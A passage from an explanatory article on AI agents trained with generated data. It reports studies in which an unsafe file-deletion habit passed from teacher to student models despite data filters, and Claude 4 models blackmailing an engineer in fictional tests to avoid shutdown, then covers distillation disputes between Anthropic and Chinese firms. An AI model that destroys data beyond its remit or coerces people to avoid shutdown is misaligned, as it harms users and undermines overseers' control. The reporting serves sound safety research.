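δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt is only about numbers. This is guaranteed only if the two models start from the same parameters. The calculation doesn't explain everything, since real training takes many steps and the owl teacher got its trait from an instruction, not from a change to its parameters.

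Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt.

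This is only partly reassuring, because developers have good reasons to use LoRA. When Laskar and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on all three tool-calling data sets. A developer who tests a student under only one prompt could also miss a trait that appears under another.

### A deletion habit that passed through the filters

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether tool-use trajectories can carry a trait in the same way. They trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it plan harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. They discarded every trajectory that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "wipe". They then trained a student, which started as the same model, on the remaining trajectories.

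The student then handled ambiguous cases, such as a suspicious file that it could archive, flag or delete. A comparison student learned from a teacher whose training tasks used reversible actions instead of deletion.

| Agent | First action was destructive | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
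| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In a simpler test where the agent only wrote a plan, Dang and colleagues added a model to screen the training data for any hint of destruction. It removed one trajectory out of 1,200, and the habit didn't weaken. Rates varied widely across three training runs, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The student models mostly complied when the prompt explicitly ruled out deletion.

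Filters check each example separately, but a habit like this may show up only in the data as a whole. The filter could even have helped pass the habit on, because which tasks are discarded can carry information about the teacher. But this can't be the full explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models when the filter kept most of the data.

Stricter versions of the checks in Toucan or APIGen-MT would therefore probably not solve the problem. Using a teacher from a different model family should help but isn't guaranteed to. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, although the rate fell in one of its three runs. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations.

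Human demonstrations should avoid this problem, because a person shares no parameters with the student. People's habits can still affect a student, but someone reading the data is more likely to notice them.

### Which material improved Claude's conduct

A developer can also use generated data to improve a model's conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests that presented an agent with an ethical dilemma, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in coverage, because nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools.

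They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of generated conversations and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Training material | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
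| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The advice set worked as well as one 28 times its size, even though it contained only chats and the tests required the model to use tools. It also produced the best overall result on a broader assessment of conduct. Training on cases like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

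Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change which values a model learns from later fine-tuning. Adding tool definitions to safety exercises helped a little too, even though the exercises never required the tools.

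Models wrote nearly all the training text. For the advice set, Claude invented the dilemmas, wrote the users' messages, answered them, and revised its answers to fit the constitution better. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. People supplied the constitution, a description of the problem and the instructions for each stage. They also wrote notes on what made Claude's drafts unrealistic, such as users who introduce themselves by name or write long, tidy messages.

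Sonnet 4 was both teacher and student here, and it learned to behave better than before. The teacher's prompt included guidance that the student didn't get, much like the hints in *Memento No More*. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 as the generator over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to this misbehaviour.

The study doesn't compare generated conversations with human-written ones, so it doesn't establish that generated ones are better. It does suggest that a fairly small amount of human writing can guide a very large amount of generated text. The results come from Anthropic's own tests of its own models, mostly the small and mid-sized ones.

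### Who may use a teacher

The best teacher for a task may belong to a company that forbids customers from training rival models on its output. Developers can avoid this restriction by using open models, as Toucan did for all three of its teachers, but these may not be the strongest available.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. It listed tool use among the targets for Moonshot (3.4 million exchanges) and MiniMax (13 million). Anthropic accepts that training on another model's output is a legitimate method, but objects to doing so covertly and without permission.

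In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
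|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. An exchange is much smaller than a trajectory, since an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. Anthropic also alleges uses beyond trajectories, saying that Zhipu had Claude write tasks and score training data, and that Xiaomi had it reconstruct software environments from records of users' sessions.

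These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check them without its account records. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when its article appeared. When the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Alibaba hadn't answered its request for comment. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology.

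After several US agencies issued an advisory making similar allegations, China's commerce ministry called them groundless. The ministry argued that developers everywhere, including in the United States, learn from one another's models in this way (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The dispute affects how much we can learn about generated data from the success of Chinese models. Lyu and colleagues concluded from five Chinese models' technical reports that synthetic data is now central to training agents. Four of those models come from companies that Anthropic has accused, though Anthropic doesn't link the exchanges to those particular models. If Claude did help train them, they are weaker evidence that a developer can build a strong agent from generated data without access to a stronger model.
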